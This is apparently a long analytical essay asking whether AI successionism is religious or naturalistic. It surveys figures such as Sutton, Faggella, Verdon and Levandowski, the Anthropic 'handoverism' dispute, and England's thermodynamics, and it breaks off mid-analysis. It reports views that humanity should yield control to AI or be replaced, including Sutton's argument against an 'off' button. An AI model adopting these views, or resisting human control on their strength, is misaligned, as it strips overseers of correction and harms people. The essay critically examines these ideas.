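# Is AI successionism a religious eschatology or a naturalistic ethics?

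## What is AI successionism, and what is in dispute?

AI successionism is the view that it would be good for artificial intelligence to succeed humanity as the dominant form of mind, or that this is inevitable and people should welcome it. Its adherents include an eminent computer scientist, a physicist who started an online movement and a market researcher who hosts symposia on the subject. Some are content for humans to die out, while others want humans to merge with machines or live alongside them. Critics call the view a religion of the end times presented as science. Adherents more often present it as an ethics grounded in physics, evolution or the value of minds of any kind. The label is fairly new, and Sigal Samuel found that not everyone at a gathering of successionists applied it to themselves (*The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Vox, 2026).

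### Four separate claims

Writers on both sides tend to run four claims together:

1. AI will succeed humanity.
2. That would be a good thing.
3. People should try to bring it about sooner.
4. Human extinction would be acceptable, provided the right sort of AI came afterwards.

A person can hold any one of these and reject the one after it.

People often predict that AI will displace humans without believing that this would be good. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the industry had settled into a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the force driving society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people agreed because they shared an intuition that this was inevitable, not because they believed the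 outcome was good. Ball, who later adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), despises the consensus and also doubts its timing. He thinks that if believers had heard today's systems described five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is, though he conceded that companies run by AI might yet beat human ones. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes the same resignation in San Francisco, where an employee of a large AI laboratory told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other.

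Such a forecast does not imply a value judgement. People resist many things they expect to lose to, such as ageing, and a late succession might be much better than an early one.

Thinking that succession would be good is a further step, and people who take it have different reservations. The essay *why i am not a successionist* says that building a worthy AI successor is worth trying if human extinction is nearly unavoidable, but rejects choosing one on the grounds that it would be better than our own descendants. *Should The Future Be Human?*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, judges succession by whether the AIs would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals or something closer to a hive mind, and whether they would have art and curiosity. Neither essay welcomes succession unconditionally, which is the position critics usually have in mind.

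Whether to hurry is a question about means, which Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who hosts the symposia, separates from the question of ends with a three-by-three grid. According to the podcast London Futurists, one side of the grid lists the futures people want and the other lists the methods they favour for getting there. In the interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, the futures run from preservation of humanity through progression to ascension. The two choices are independent. For example, someone who wants an AI heir of very high moral quality has a reason to go slowly, since a rushed one might turn out capable but worthless.

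The word "extinction" is ambiguous. Émile Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving any successors. Torres, a philosopher and one of the fiercest critics of these ideas, argues that many people who talk of preventing "human extinction" care only about the final kind, because they count posthuman descendants as human. The distinction is useful, but Torres then groups very different people under "pro-extinctionism". One is the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that humans should engineer their own extinction once the planet's resources would do more good if used for artificial creatures. Shiller advocates extinction outright, and his argument does not depend on a forecast. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once said that he would sacrifice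 humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. That was a trade-off he would accept in a thought experiment rather than something he proposes to do. He is also among the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence, because he expects that real superintelligences would not care about each other or have fun.

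### From "mind children" to the symposia

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its most durable image in his book *Mind Children* (1988), which presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that our genes have "finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competing with one another, and that a "post-biological" age is coming in which "the children of our minds" flourish. Most parents hope that their children will outlive them, so if machines are our children, a world without us starts to look like a normal, good outcome. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, made the same comparison decades later. In a newspaper essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child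 who did the wrong thing.

The best-known quarrel over the idea took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* traces the account to *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, so the wording depends on Tegmark's memory. Samuel recounts that Page also accused Musk of "speciesism", a term from animal ethics for favouring one's own species without a good reason, by analogy with racism. Musk disagreed at the time, but he has since described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one. Teslo takes this to mean that Musk has come to accept the possibility.

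The people who will come up most often in what follows differ over what should become of humans.

- Sutton accepts replacement. He holds that succession is inevitable, that it may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist it.
- Faggella wants a successor too, but only one that deserves the position. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks guests what comes after man and how to define and create a worthy successor.
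- Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022, a movement that wants technology and AI sped up. He professes no particular loyalty to biological life, and would press on even at humanity's expense.
- Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, gives the name "Cosmists" to people who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction.
- Ben Goertzel, also an AI researcher, uses the word Cosmism for something gentler: merger with technology for those who want it, and coexistence with those who would rather stay human.

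In June 2025 Faggella held an event called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" in a San Francisco mansion. According to Torres, Faggella said the guests included company founders and researchers from all the top Western laboratories. Faggella defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, control the government and determine the future course of life.

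A second, invitation-only symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. The organisers let Samuel in on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to its current torch, which he said may not be the best one. The audience applauded loudly. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

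Over drinks afterwards, people held different views. A biologist wanted AI to work out how humans should merge with it, and then to direct both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from one of the major AI companies was content for no humans to survive. He reasoned that because AIs have learned from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on.

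It is unclear how common these views are. Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view, and Torres places it close to the mainstream of Silicon Valley. Teslo has overheard people defend it but thinks it is neither popular nor common. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, takes a position in between. Futurism reports him saying that few people hold the belief, but that they are in very influential positions. All of this evidence is anecdotal. The people on a guest list, Carson among them, do not necessarily share the view, and an unnamed researcher's opinion, given on a hotel balcony, does not establish a company's policy. Lanier's estimate fits the evidence best, if only because it is the most cautious.

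### Handing over decisions

A related dispute, easily confused with the one over succession, became public in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a view common among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more intelligent than people. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They say it makes little sense for humans to keep driving once statistics show that the machine drives more safely.

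Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Executives at other companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future.

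Amodei wrote the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to Amanda Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he complained that the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. In Mills's second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei also accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

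Observers disagree about how to interpret the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged the reply consistent with everything else Amodei had said publicly. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The claim about employees rests on anonymous sources, but Amodei's own remarks are on the record. Most of them concern particular kinds of decisions, though the passage about distributing resources covers far more than driving a car.

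People can give AI power without wanting it to succeed humanity. A hospital that lets software set drug doses can take that decision back, and it judges the software by its patients' health. Even a far larger transfer of power can keep human welfare as its aim. Teslo uses the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI, and distinguishes it from successionism, whose adherents would welcome humanity's end. More fundamentally, a handoverist wants AI to rule because humans would fare better under it, whereas a successionist sees the worth of the AI's own existence as a reason that would hold even if humans fared worse.

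The distinction is less clear once nobody can revoke the handover. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander as saying that, if people could build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that its aims were good, he would prefer to let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Such an AI would be the dominant mind in any ordinary sense of the words. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor also concerns who controls the government, and includes nothing about extinction. A permanent handover could therefore deliver much of what successionists hope for, even if the people who approved it did not share their reasons.

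People can dislike the prospect without having a way to avoid it. Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he knows of, apart from not building superintelligence, is unstable or worse. Amodei's stated position, with AI under democratic control, is a form of delegation. Whether such control would last is more a question about politics and engineering than about what has value.

### What "religious" and "naturalistic" mean

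Eschatology is the doctrine of the last things. It can concern a single person's death and what follows it or, as in this report, where the world's history is going and how it will reach fulfilment. Some eschatologies are apocalyptic stories, which Just Tech's *the ai apocalypse* divides into stages: disillusionment with the present world, a prophecy, a time of trials that usually leaves only the worthy, and a climax at which humanity's survival is at stake. A doctrine of steady ascent towards a perfected final state, without catastrophe, is also an eschatology, and cheerful successionists are more likely to hold a doctrine of this kind.

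Scholars define religion in two main ways. Substantive definitions go by what people believe. In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed belief in spiritual beings as the minimum. Functional definitions go by what beliefs and practices do for people, such as binding them into a community or giving them a sense of what matters most. These definitions owe much to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who in 1912 described religion as uniting its followers in a moral community around sacred things. Both have well-known faults. Durkheim objected that Tylor's definition excludes forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter. Under a purely functional definition, nationalism counts as a religion, and perhaps devoted football support does too.

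Whether successionism counts as a religion depends largely on the definition used. Most successionist views don't meet Tylor's definition, because a superintelligent machine, however godlike, would be a physical artefact, not a spirit. Under the functional definition, a doctrine that gives its followers a part in a cosmic story could count as a religion.

"Naturalistic ethics" is also ambiguous. In a weak sense, it means any ethics that makes no supernatural claims. This includes utilitarianism and Shiller's case for artificial creatures, which needs only finite resources and a comparison of how well different lives go. In a strong sense, it means an ethics that derives its values from facts of nature, so that a direction is good because evolution or physics tends that way. Tegmark's account of Page uses the phrase "natural and desirable", and a naturalist in the strong sense would treat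 "natural" as grounds for "desirable". Anyone who does so has to deal with David Hume's point that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is alone. A view that is naturalistic only in the weak sense avoids this problem, but that is very little reason to accept it, since plenty of bad moral theories also make no supernatural claims.

On these definitions, "religious or naturalistic?" is more than one question, because a view can be free of the supernatural and still promise a saving end to history. Marxism is the familiar precedent. It is materialist, yet many readers have found in it a story of history passing through struggle to a redeemed society. Conversely, Thomas Aquinas drew much of his ethics from human nature while working entirely within Christian theology. Samuel quotes the physicist Verdon describing e/acc as a "meta-religion" that is about "having faith"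 in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

Two questions remain, and they require different evidence. The first is whether successionist views resemble a religion, which requires comparing their doctrines, hopes and communities with those of known religions. The second is whether the arguments for these views work, which depends on whether the premises are true and the conclusions follow.

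## How far do these views resemble a religion?

The best-known version of the charge comes from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres regards transhumanism, which aims to overcome the limits of the body and lifespan through technology, as the core of the bundle.

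Their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday is mainly about where these views came from. In a summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice persist among the people now running that race. One link is Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and outspoken eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Even if this history is correct, it doesn't establish whether the current views resemble a religion.

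Torres makes that comparison elsewhere, calling TESCREAL a "secular religion". In an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres lists parallels with Christianity: immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens", which people would build by colonising space. The singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, corresponds to the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry believers up to heaven. Visions of an AI catastrophe resemble the last judgment, and cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, resembles resurrection. Torres grew up evangelical and has acknowledged that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after Torres lost that faith. This experience makes Torres a good source on how the ideas can feel to someone who holds them, but other people may have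 adopted them for other reasons.

Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, connects the two claims. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, she recalls that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted it to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Galton expected science to take over religion's work of guiding governments and private lives. Van Geuns sees a similar handover in today's announcements of an "intelligence age", which treat everything our ancestors built and wrote as scaffolding for the systems that will supersede it. She objects to Torres's use of "secular religion" to accuse others of fake secularity. Her comparison is narrower than Torres's and closer to successionism, since it concerns the claimed right of one age to replace another.

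### Older comparisons

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology and Christianity had been entwined for a thousand years. His history begins in the ninth century with John Scotus Eriugena, a philosopher who thought that the useful arts could help people recover the perfection Adam had lost. It continues through medieval monks and Francis Bacon to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. This history helps explain why the hope of perfection through machines comes easily to people in the West, but it can't establish that any particular engineer holds that hope.

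Lanier, a critic from within the industry, attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). These beliefs ended with the expectation that computers would soon transform life and matter, perhaps in about 2020, after which being human would be either impossible or unrecognisable. Ten years later, in a newspaper essay, he described the culture around AI as a new religion expressed through engineering. Torres quotes him as saying later that some people in AI don't want a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world when their commitment should be to the AI of the future. This is a closer religious parallel than most, since Christians have a long history of giving up family life for the sake of a coming kingdom, but it rests on Lanier's recollection of conversations.

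The joke about a "Rapture of the Nerds" dates from the same period. It is usually credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, whose *The Cassini Division* (1998) has a character dismiss the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the more familiar wording as the title of a comic novel in 2012. The joke therefore began as teasing by science fiction writers who know the ideas well.

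Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studies how people talk about AI. For a 2020 paper she collected tweets in which people called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", often because a platform had brought them good fortune. In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, she says that futurists absorb old religious ideas by "epistemic osmosis", without necessarily noticing. A common example is the reworking of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand. She finds that the borrowings come mostly from a thin version of Western Protestantism. In that version God is little more than a list of powers, such as knowing everything, and an advanced machine fits that list fairly easily.

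Singler places religious talk about AI on a spectrum from metaphorical to metaphysical, and says that nobody can entirely know where a given speaker stands. A person who calls a machine "godlike" may only mean that it is very powerful, so any comparison with religion has to look at doctrines as well as vocabulary.

### Geraci's four criteria

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has the most exact account of what those doctrines would be. He compared the writings of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, including 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and named the resulting pattern "Apocalyptic AI". As Geraci and Robinson (2019) restate it in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, it is a belief with four parts:

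1. The universe is dualistic, divided into mind and body, with matching divisions between machine and biology and between software and hardware.
2. People in this universe experience alienation, because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world of computation, which AIs occupy, will overcome that alienation. Moravec calls it the "Mind Fire".
4. Human beings will live there too, having escaped mortality by uploading their minds into machines.

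Geraci also finds a two-stage history in these writings. In it, technology first produces a paradise on Earth and then overthrows biological life, much as the thousand-year reign of Jesus precedes the New Jerusalem.

Geraci drew the pattern from Moravec and Kurzweil, so their match with it is not very informative. A match with people he did not have in mind would be more so. The fourth part of the pattern fits successionism especially poorly, because someone who expects machines to replace humanity but does not expect to become one has no personal salvation to look forward to.

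### Three kinds of Cosmist

The founder of Russian Cosmism, the nineteenth-century thinker Nikolai Fedorov, was openly religious. He held that God gave people science so that they could physically resurrect everyone who had ever died. Humanity would then have to settle other planets, because the Earth would be too small for everyone. Not all his successors kept the theology. The Biocosmist poet Alexander Svyatogor also wanted immortality and spaceflight, but he described his movement as at war with religion and mysticism.

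Goertzel borrowed the name "Cosmism" for a much more relaxed view. His *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), subtitled "Practical Philosophy for the Posthuman Age", includes ten "Cosmist Convictions", to which the futurist Giulio Prisco contributed. Prisco reprints them in *Knocking on Heaven's door*. According to the convictions, humans will merge with technology, those who wish to will upload their minds, and intelligent life will come to steer the cosmos. The sixth is that future science will achieve "most of the promises of religions", including resurrecting the dead "by 'copying them to the future'".

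That meets Geraci's third and fourth criteria completely. The other two fit less well. Uploading assumes that a mind can leave its body, but Goertzel expects the divide between natural and artificial to disappear. His *Some Cosmist Principles* (2010) starts from panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness, and he thinks the universe as a whole probably does too. This is spiritual, but it is the opposite of a dualism in which mind is trapped in dead matter. There is also little alienation, apart from the remark that "legacy humans" miss out on greater depth and wonder.

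In a comment beneath *What Is Cosmism?* (2009), Goertzel professed "great spiritual and conceptual sympathy" with the Russian Cosmists. Yet he classes his own Cosmism as a philosophy for living, and in *Cosmism as Old-Style Philosophy* (2009) he contrasts it with both academic philosophy and religion. Unlike most founders of religions, he also allows that his teaching may not last. He writes in the introduction to the manifesto that once minds are advanced enough, Cosmism may look about as silly as every other human philosophy, and he doubts that he will shed any tears for it.

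Prisco, by contrast, accepts the comparison. In *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism* (2015) he calls the Cosmist vision "essentially equivalent to religion", though based on science. He hopes it will give our grandchildren what traditional faiths gave our grandparents, including the hope of meeting their dead again. But he denies that the convictions are prophecies. He says the repeated "will" expresses an intention, not inevitability.

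Neither man is much of a successionist, because both leave so much room for people. Ted Chu is a purer example. His book *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), which Prisco discusses at length, urges humanity to create "Cosmic Beings" and hand evolution over to them, and calls for a new cosmic faith to inspire the work. Chu offers no personal God or afterlife, and his remedy for the fear of death is to widen one's interests until the self matters less. Prisco admires the book but finds this too cold for most people, and prefers to think of the posthumans as ourselves, grown up. Their disagreement illustrates the trouble with Geraci's fourth criterion, since the doctrine has less to offer people alive now the more completely the successors replace us.

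De Garis's Cosmists have almost no connection to Goertzel's. In *The Artilect War* (2005), they want to build "artilects", short for artificial intellects, which the book's subtitle describes as "Godlike Massively Intelligent Machines". De Garis predicts that opponents called Terrans, who regard the risk to humanity as intolerable, would fight to stop them, and he expects a war that could kill billions of people. He lists the appeal of a scientific religion among the Cosmists' motives, because they would be building gods and would find in that a purpose compatible with what they know of the universe.

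De Garis's scenario is an apocalypse in the popular sense, with a time of trials and beings of immense power at the end of it, but it meets Geraci's criteria only moderately well. The Cosmists' feeling that human affairs are puny on a cosmic scale is a version of alienation, and the artilects would have their glorious new world. But the Cosmists might not live to see it, and the people who hope to become artilects are a third party, the Cyborgists. De Garis also leaves open who would win, whereas in Revelation the outcome is certain, and that certainty is a large part of what the book offers to persecuted readers.

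De Garis later moved closer to theology. In *From Cosmism to Deism* (2011), he reasoned that if we can imagine artilects creating universes, an earlier artilect may have created ours. He still rejected the idea of a God who cares about individual people.

### Effective accelerationism and Nick Land

Verdon launched e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Gebru complained at the time of its founders' "fanaticism + god complex", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's own language makes that criticism easy to make. In his 2022 *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon says that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", meaning matter's supposed tendency to organise itself to capture and use more energy. He wants people to follow the "will of the universe" towards a "technocapital singularity", and he describes e/acc as a "meta-religion".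 This language also appealed to at least one Cosmist, Prisco, who agreed in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that we should align ourselves with the will of the universe.

The movement's most quotable theological phrase, the "thermodynamic god", comes from a post on X by the Beff Jezos account, not from those notes. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes the post without a date. In it, the account mocks rivals for claiming to build an artificial god in the human image, then continues: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." The post's last line, "We are not the same", is the punchline of a common internet meme.

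It was a joke in form, but Verdon has said that his jokes have a serious purpose. In December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman asked him whether e/acc was to some degree a cult. Verdon replied that it was fun and rebellious, and gave as an example that "we talk about thermodynamics being our God". He called the style "meta-irony", in which nobody is quite sure whether the speaker is serious, and said that the humour had served as camouflage for "deep truths". On this account he believes, without believing in a deity, that a physical process made us and that we should help it along. The word "conduit" may also advertise Verdon's company, Extropic, which designs computer chips that exploit thermodynamics.

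Asked whether e/acc is a cult, he answered that it has no ceremonies, robes or formal organisation, and that cults punish defectors whereas he encourages people to start rival versions. Those are real differences. But he also said that people today live in a "vacuum of spirituality and culture" and feel they belong to no group, which suggests he knows the movement meets a need for spirituality and belonging. Under a functional definition of religion, meeting that need matters more than lacking ceremonies or robes.

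E/acc nonetheless matches Geraci's pattern poorly. Verdon wants consciousness to move to non-biological hardware, but in his physics life is continuous with the rest of matter, which leaves little room for dualism. The movement treats pessimism and regulation as the enemy and hardly mentions the misery of having a body. Later in the same podcast interview, Verdon doubts that a singularity will happen at any single point in time, because physical limits would slow growth, so e/acc also lacks a moment of rupture. The notes don't promise individual people a place in the world to come, either.

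The notes credit the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In the 1990s Land described it as something closer to an invasion by an artificial intelligence that reaches back from the future and assembles itself out of human markets and machines. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in *Meltdown* (1994). His circle at Warwick University combined this idea with demons, numerology and invented occult systems. In 2013 he began using the name "Gnon", a reversed acronym for "Nature or Nature's God", which lets a writer invoke the authority of reality without deciding whether God exists.

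Some readers call Land a gnostic. The ancient Gnostics taught that a lesser god had botched the material world, and that secret knowledge could free the divine spark in certain people and return it to its source. Land's work resembles this in its contempt for the existing human order, its intelligence from outside and its air of secret knowledge, but it has no divine spark to rescue. In his story, capital escapes and uses people up as material. The label fits better in the loose sense of the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who in the 1950s applied "gnosticism" to modern movements that sought salvation within history. That sense also covers Marxism and many other movements, so readers learn little from it about Land in particular.

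Verdon inherited another idea from Land's circle, "hyperstition", a belief that helps to make itself true. He told Fridman that doom is hyperstitious and that people who believe in a better future make it more likely. This is perhaps the closest e/acc comes to religious faith, because believing becomes a duty whatever the current evidence. But if the future depends on how many people believe in it, physics has not already determined it.

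### A church for AI

Only one of these projects registered as a church. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded Way of the Future and stated its purpose in tax filings as the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on AI. The magazine Wired made the church famous in 2017. Its programme was also successionist. Levandowski told Wired that he wanted a peaceful transfer of control over the planet from people to machines, and hoped that the machines would treat people as respected elders.

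His idea of God was practical. As Singler describes it in Farsight, an AI need not make thunder and lightning, and if it does everything a god can do, it effectively is one. She compares this to a Turing test for divinity. Most religious believers would find the idea absurd, because they do not believe engineers can create God by meeting a specification.

Levandowski's church, the most explicitly religious project in the field, existed legally but had no building, regular meetings or ceremonies. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity, then announced a revival in 2023. It is doubtful that the church passes Tylor's test, because its god would be a machine. It hardly passes Geraci's at all, because Levandowski asked for good treatment, not eternal life as an upload.

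### Sutton and Faggella

Of these views, Sutton's resembles a religion least. His belief that succession is inevitable gives history a direction and perhaps meets a version of Geraci's third criterion. But his case for succession does not depend on a soul that could leave its body, a horror of mortality or a place for himself among the machines. He asks people to accept their own displacement gracefully, which is not a distinctively religious request. Some religions have asked for something similar, but so have Stoics, and parents accept something similar when they make a will.

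Faggella comes closer to religion, mostly in tone. His image of consciousness as a flame might appear in a sermon, and Torres quotes him as calling a worthy successor "the great (and ultimately, only) moral aim" of artificial general intelligence. A single aim that outranks all others is a mark of religion under functional definitions, and his symposia bring together people who share it. But Faggella also invites speakers who reject his premise, and his view lacks the assurance of an eschatology because a worthy successor is a goal that people could fail to reach.

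### What the comparison leaves out

Geraci and Robinson describe an apocalyptic movement that makes a useful comparison, the Panacea Society. It began in the English town of Bedford in 1919, after its founder, Mabel Barltrop, and three followers declared her to be the daughter of God. Members bought houses near her to await the return of Jesus in what they believed was the original Garden of Eden. They campaigned for bishops to open a sealed box of prophecies, and they posted squares of linen carrying Barltrop's breath to thousands of people, who put them in tap water as a cure for all ills. The last member, who still expected Jesus to return, died in 2012.

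In the strict sense, an apocalypse is a text in which God reveals what is hidden, and none of these writers claims to have received a revelation. They offer arguments and forecasts, which outsiders can check. Successionists also have no equivalent of religious ritual. Way of the Future promised worship but barely practiced it, and e/acc has memes. Successionists hold symposia and write newsletters, as people do in many fields that nobody calls religious.

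Successionist futures also offer little justice. 4 Ezra and Revelation came from communities that had suffered under Rome and looked forward to a day when God would punish the oppressors and vindicate the faithful. Moravec, by contrast, is alienated from his own biology. In most successionist futures, power goes to whoever is most intelligent, and no one makes amends to the people who lost out along the way.

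These thinkers differ in how open their views are to correction. Goertzel expects to outgrow his. Verdon says in the Fridman interview that he invites scepticism, but just before that he compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it. That confidence may well be justified for the physics, but he extends it to the course civilisation should take, and there he is much harder to argue with than a scientist defending a hypothesis.

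## Do physics and cosmic evolution support the ethics?

Verdon, Sutton and Faggella each place AI in a long story that begins with simple matter and leads to minds beyond ours. Verdon derives a duty from this story, Sutton derives mainly a forecast, and Faggella's argument does not depend on it.

### Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

In the notes he published as Beff, Verdon appeals to free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. When something uses free energy up, or "dissipates" it, the energy ends as waste heat and the world's entropy, roughly its disorder, goes up. At its strongest the argument runs like this:

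1. Physics favours matter that captures more free energy and dissipates it.
2. Intelligent systems capture and dissipate more than unintelligent ones.
3. So the universe tends towards more intelligence.
4. People should help the universe go where it already tends to go.
5. So people should speed up AI, even if the minds that result are not biological.

For the first premise Verdon cites dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. The best-known mathematics behind it comes from England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, written when he was at MIT. England starts from a rule about microscopic events: the more heat a process gives off, the likelier it is compared with the same process running backwards. One bacterium readily becomes two. Two bacteria never turn back into one bacterium and its food, although the laws of motion don't strictly forbid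 it. England worked out the least that this one-way character must cost. If something copies itself at a rate g and falls back into its original ingredients at a rate δ, then for each copy:

heat released ÷ temperature + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the unit of entropy is Boltzmann's constant.

Suppose that something copies itself 1,000 times as fast as it falls apart. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so each copy must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. A replicator that produces 7 units and one that produces 7 million both satisfy the formula. Because the formula only sets a minimum, it gives no reason to think that the second is more likely to exist than the first, or that most replicators produce more entropy than they must.

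Verdon writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The 2013 paper does contain an exponential, but it compares a process with its own reverse, not one possible future with another.

One passage in the paper does help him. England points out that if two replicators are equally durable and have the same internal entropy, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. He concludes that a replicator's maximum fitness depends on how well it exploits the energy around it. But this is an upper limit, and most organisms may be far below it. England says thermodynamics might allow the gut bacterium *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster than it does while giving off the same amount of heat. The slow machinery that builds its proteins probably limits its growth.

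England describes a second way for a replicator to succeed, which is to be simpler and fall apart sooner. A self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies roughly 10. DNA lasts around 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so it can't copy itself using the same reaction. This result sits awkwardly with the expectation that thermodynamics favours ever greater civilisations.

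Physicists also disagree about what the formula means. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives the underlying relation using deterministic instead of random dynamics, so the foundation looks sound. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the same general framework but denies that it connects heat with how fast living things multiply and die, because organisms die and break down into something other than their food, by a process independent of the one that made them. *E. coli* dies at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, which puts the minimum heat at 7.6 units, less than a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its chemical fuel. England estimates that the bacterium actually produces about 330 billion units.

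England had put *E. coli* much closer to the limit, at less than six times the minimum, because he used the probability that every peptide bond in the cell breaks, an extremely unlikely event, instead of the ordinary death rate. His 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, put the figure at less than three. The bacterium is therefore either a few times or more than 40 billion times above the minimum, depending on the kind of decay considered. I think most readers would agree that Kolchinsky's estimate is better, since bacteria actually die in the way he describes.

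England introduced dissipative adaptation proper in a 2015 article in *Nature Nanotechnology*. It concerns matter constantly driven by an outside source of energy, such as light or shaking. Such matter can absorb enough energy to cross a barrier into a new arrangement, then lose that energy as heat and be unable to return. Over time it may settle into arrangements that look designed to absorb energy from that particular source. This theory compares one future with another, so it is closer to what Verdon needs. But the odds of each arrangement also depend on how much energy it stores and how easily matter can reach it, and either factor can outweigh the rest. In 2021 Pavel Chvykov and colleagues, including England, reported in *Science* that a swarm of small flapping robots settled into orderly patterns of movement. The best predictor of order was how little the robots' own motion jostled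 them at random, rather than how much energy they dissipated. The first premise therefore holds for some driven systems but is not a universal law.

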